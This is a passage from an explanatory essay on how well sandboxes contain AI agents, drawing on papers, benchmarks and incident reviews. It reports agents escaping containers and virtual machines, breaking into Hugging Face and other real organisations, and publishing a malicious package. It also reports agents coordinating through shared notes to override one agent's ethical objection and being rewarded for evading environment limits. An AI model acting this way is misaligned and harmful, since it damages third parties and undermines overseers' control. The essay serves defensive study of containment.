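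The pessimistic reading is that attackers benefit more, because they need only one flaw and defenders have to fix them all. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and a model can help them turn it into an attack before everyone has updated. Even a vague warning may be enough for them to find the flaw. In a May discussion reproduced in Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2026), one participant wanted to stop announcing security releases in advance, because anyone who saw the notice could run a model and find the bug. Alex Crichton, a wasmtime maintainer, was wary of being among the first to change the policy. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) had given three days' notice, but the notice for the 21 May release came only a day ahead.

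The Open Source Security Foundation argues in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI changes the speed of attacks and fixes but not security fundamentals, such as giving each program as little access as possible. For a sandbox inside the harness's process, however, speed can decide whether an attack succeeds, because a single unpatched escape exposes everything the harness holds.

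Updating quickly takes a lot of work. Between April and December, wasmtime's long-term version 36 went from release 36.0.7 to 36.0.24, or one release every two weeks on average. Support for version 24 ended in August, so it didn't get October's fixes. A firm whose agent library includes wasmtime may also have to wait for the library's maintainers to update.

There is little sign so far that attackers have used these flaws. Wasmtime's maintainers had reported no attacks using the October bugs when The Hacker News wrote about them, a week after the fix. In 2021 the hosting company Fastly discovered an earlier Cranelift flaw when it noticed programs on its service behaving strangely. Fastly's *Memory access due to code generation flaw in Cranelift module* reports that the company then checked its customers' programs and found none built to exploit the flaw. Fastly could do this because it had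 the programs. If a harness deletes each snippet after running it, investigators would have nothing to examine, so the firm with the invoice agent should keep copies.

Wasmtime's record fits the optimistic reading better than PraisonAI's. Wasmtime's team searches its own code and can repair each fault it finds. In a framework that filters ordinary Python, a search may keep finding new escape routes as long as the language has them, and a fix to the blocklist closes only the routes someone has reported.

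## What capability tests and incident reports show

Wasmtime's developers asked language models to look for flaws. An agent with some other task would need a reason to attack its own sandbox. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) described one such reason years before these agents existed. A system that aims for a high score on a test may do best by taking control of the test.

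### A prediction from 2016

One example is an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and aims only for a high score. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number its field can hold. An AI that explored the game thoroughly might find the same bugs. The program that passes the score to the AI might allow an even larger number, which the AI could reach by also breaking out of the simulated game console. The AI would then have been rewarded for each escape and would be running code on a server.

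Babcock and colleagues expected many systems under test to try to control their test environments and to look for security flaws that would help them do so. Testing whether a system is safe could therefore be dangerous in itself.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2016) argues that a programming language could not contain an AGI by itself. A program with no network functions can't contact anything in principle, but programs in safe languages usually call libraries written in unsafe ones, and even safe code can cause hardware faults such as Rowhammer. Operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines had bugs as well. The follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), reports critical vulnerabilities from the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualization product it examined.

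They therefore proposed several different kinds of layers, so that one bug wouldn't defeat them all, and put alarms in the outer ones. They also wanted to prevent tests on the same hardware from passing information to each other. They saw containment as a way to study an AI while developers made it safer, and didn't expect it to work in the long term.

### Models that people told to escape

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) tests part of this prediction with SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks. In each task, a model works inside a container, which shares the host's kernel, and must read a file outside the container. The researchers planted a known flaw in every task, such as an unsafe setting or an unpatched kernel. They told the model to escape but not which flaw to use. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so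 a model that escapes the container is still confined.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their runs, but never in the two hardest groups of tasks. Less than five months after Opus 4.5 came out, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which escaped at least once in every task. Better models explain only part of the improvement, because the newer models could use 100 million tokens per run and the older ones only 2.5 million. Many of the original runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of attempts.

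These results measure how well a model can exploit a flaw that is definitely present, but not how often a well-maintained container has one. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs ended with a crashed sandbox, which might alert the operator of a real system.

The security company Trail of Bits tried a stronger barrier. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), published in August, a researcher describes asking GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of a virtual machine on the researcher's own computer. The researcher strengthened the barrier after each success:

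| Barrier | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The researcher's usual virtual machine | the host froze |
| The same, after updating the host's kernel | the agent escaped through flaws that the Linux distribution hadn't fixed |
| Virtual-machine software rebuilt from the latest source | the agent escaped through three previously unknown flaws and one that the distribution hadn't fixed |
| Firecracker, a virtual-machine system with fewer features to attack | the host froze, but the agent didn't escape |

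Trail of Bits counts the first outcome as an escape, though the agent never got the file it was after. The test used one computer running an older version of Linux, and the agent ran for about 12 hours with little help. The test is strong evidence that such an escape is possible, but it can't show how likely one is.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that the same model also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that together allow an escape from V8's heap sandbox. This software barrier is meant to keep a memory error in the JavaScript engine from damaging the rest of the process. OpenAI's researchers used the model for the search and checked its findings, much as wasmtime's developers did. The result is evidence that models can find such flaws, but not that an agent has used them to escape.

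### Agents that had another task

In OpenAI's tests of July 2026, agents escaped their sandbox without being asked to. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their tasks. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets.

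Two agents also gained full control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox. One of them tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls, an extra layer of protection, blocked it until it found a way through the package service, which the controls had to allow.

The agents behaved much as predicted in 2016. The 198 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded a model in training for getting around the limits of its environment, and that this behavior became more common during one training run.

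*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's review of its own tests, describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left the connection open.

The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but concluded that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, and used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three cases are too few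 to show that newer models behave better.

OpenAI (2026) reports that its own models also reached the internet from Irregular's environment, and that one broke into a real website. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It recorded 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving an OpenAI model.

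Human attackers can exploit the same kinds of weakness. Willison describes an attack by the security company Parameter Labs on ChatGPT's previews, which display small web applications in a browser sandbox. The surrounding page trusted messages from the sandbox, so an attacker could read another user's private data.

### What failed

These cases fall into four groups. The last column gives a similar failure for the rebuilt invoice agent.

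| What failed | Cases | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation mechanism | Marchand and colleagues' kernel and runtime flaws; Trail of Bits' virtual machine; the virtual machine around OpenAI's sandbox | a snippet breaks out of the interpreter and the WebAssembly engine |
| Permitted service | OpenAI's package service; internet access at the UK institute | a flaw in `read_invoice` lets the snippet use the harness's authority |
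| Configuration | Irregular's open connection; Marchand and colleagues' unsafe settings | a developer adds a general web function for debugging and forgets to remove it |
| Later program that trusted the output | the scanner that ran Claude's package; ChatGPT's page around its previews | accounting software automatically pays the total it receives |

Most of the sandboxes used containers or virtual machines, which Anthropic's products also use. The cases therefore provide little direct evidence of how well an interpreter or a WebAssembly engine would confine a capable model. They do show that separation enforced by the operating system or processor isn't sufficient either. The last three rows apply to any sandbox, because even a perfect interpreter can't correct a bad setting or a carelessly written program outside it.

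Trail of Bits blames the virtual machine's failure on how much software the agent could attack, including code for networking and displays. An interpreter with two host functions has fewer features to attack, though its engine may still be large.

### Rare events in many runs

Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs, of which six led to unauthorised access. The share is

6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.0000426, or about 0.004% a run

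If every run had this chance independently of the others, the chance of at least one such event in 10,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 0.0000426)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.35

An event that happens about once in 23,500 runs has a 35% chance of happening at least once in a batch of 10,000, so a company that runs thousands of snippets a day can't dismiss it.

But the runs weren't independent. Four of the six came from one evaluation, whose fictional target shared a name with a real company's website, and all six depended on the same misunderstanding about internet access. Counting three incidents instead of six runs lowers the result from 35% to 19%. Neither figure would predict what happens elsewhere, because repeating the faulty evaluation could cause an incident in many runs, while 10,000 runs without a network connection might cause none.

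The 0.004% is also not an escape rate, because Claude used a connection that was already open. An escape rate would need a count of attempts against a working sandbox, as in the experiment suggested earlier for Monty. A better denominator for the reported figure would be the number of runs that used the faulty environment, which Anthropic doesn't give.

The review also shows that rare events can go unnoticed for months. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found it in July. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had detected the intrusion.

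### Poor sandboxes or more skilful models

Some security specialists blame the sandboxes. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks a freely available model from 2025 could have done something similar with the right harness. He thinks the events at OpenAI surprise only people who assumed the company's sandboxes were sound.

OpenAI's handling of the warnings supports this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym test, which they decided not to stop. The agents then overloaded the package service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its security tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet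 the next day. Anthropic also attributes its incidents more to the harness and how it was operated than to Claude's aims.

Others think the models' skill has changed the problem. Schneier (2026) writes in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that a virtual machine "won't work" for this purpose, and cites Trail of Bits' test. That test is the best evidence for this view because updating the software didn't stop the agent. OpenAI's agents also found previously unknown flaws in the package service, so OpenAI couldn't have patched them in advance.

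Green (2026), a cryptography professor, argues in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the companies contained their agents so badly that no one can tell which explanation is right. This criticism is fair for the incidents, where better monitoring or a closed connection could have prevented much of the harm. Trail of Bits' test is more informative because it separates old flaws from new ones. It suggests that an ordinary virtual machine is now too weak to contain the most capable agents, even when its software is up to date, while a smaller system such as Firecracker may still contain them for a time.

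Both sides want better sandboxes but disagree about how much these can achieve. OpenAI now argues for several independent controls, so that an agent has to defeat all of them, much as Babcock and colleagues proposed. It also reports that models attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often when given the instructions and harness from its Codex product. That result is preliminary, and instructions can't stop an agent that ignores them.

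### Agents that never leave their sandboxes

Green thinks both sides overlook a third danger. Useful agents need to exchange information with the outside world, so even a perfect sandbox must let some messages through. Because people can't read them all, the operator must trust another model to decide which are safe.

At first, OpenAI's agents needed no security flaw to leave each other notes in the package service, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials that let them store files there. Green describes an agent that had judged an attack on Hugging Face "clearly unethical" but changed course after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The message arrived through a service that both agents could use, so the isolation mechanism did not block it.

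Personal assistants could influence each other in the same way through email or shared documents. Green warns of a worm, a piece of text that takes control of one agent and makes it send the text to others. OpenAI has evidence that models will pass on such instructions, though Green knows of no such worm outside a laboratory.

Babcock and colleagues' rule against communication between tests would have prevented the notes, but it can't protect assistants whose purpose is to communicate. A narrow host function such as `send_total` can help, because a misled invoice agent couldn't use it to mail an attacker's text to another agent. The text could still spread if the clerk pasted the agent's answer into another assistant.
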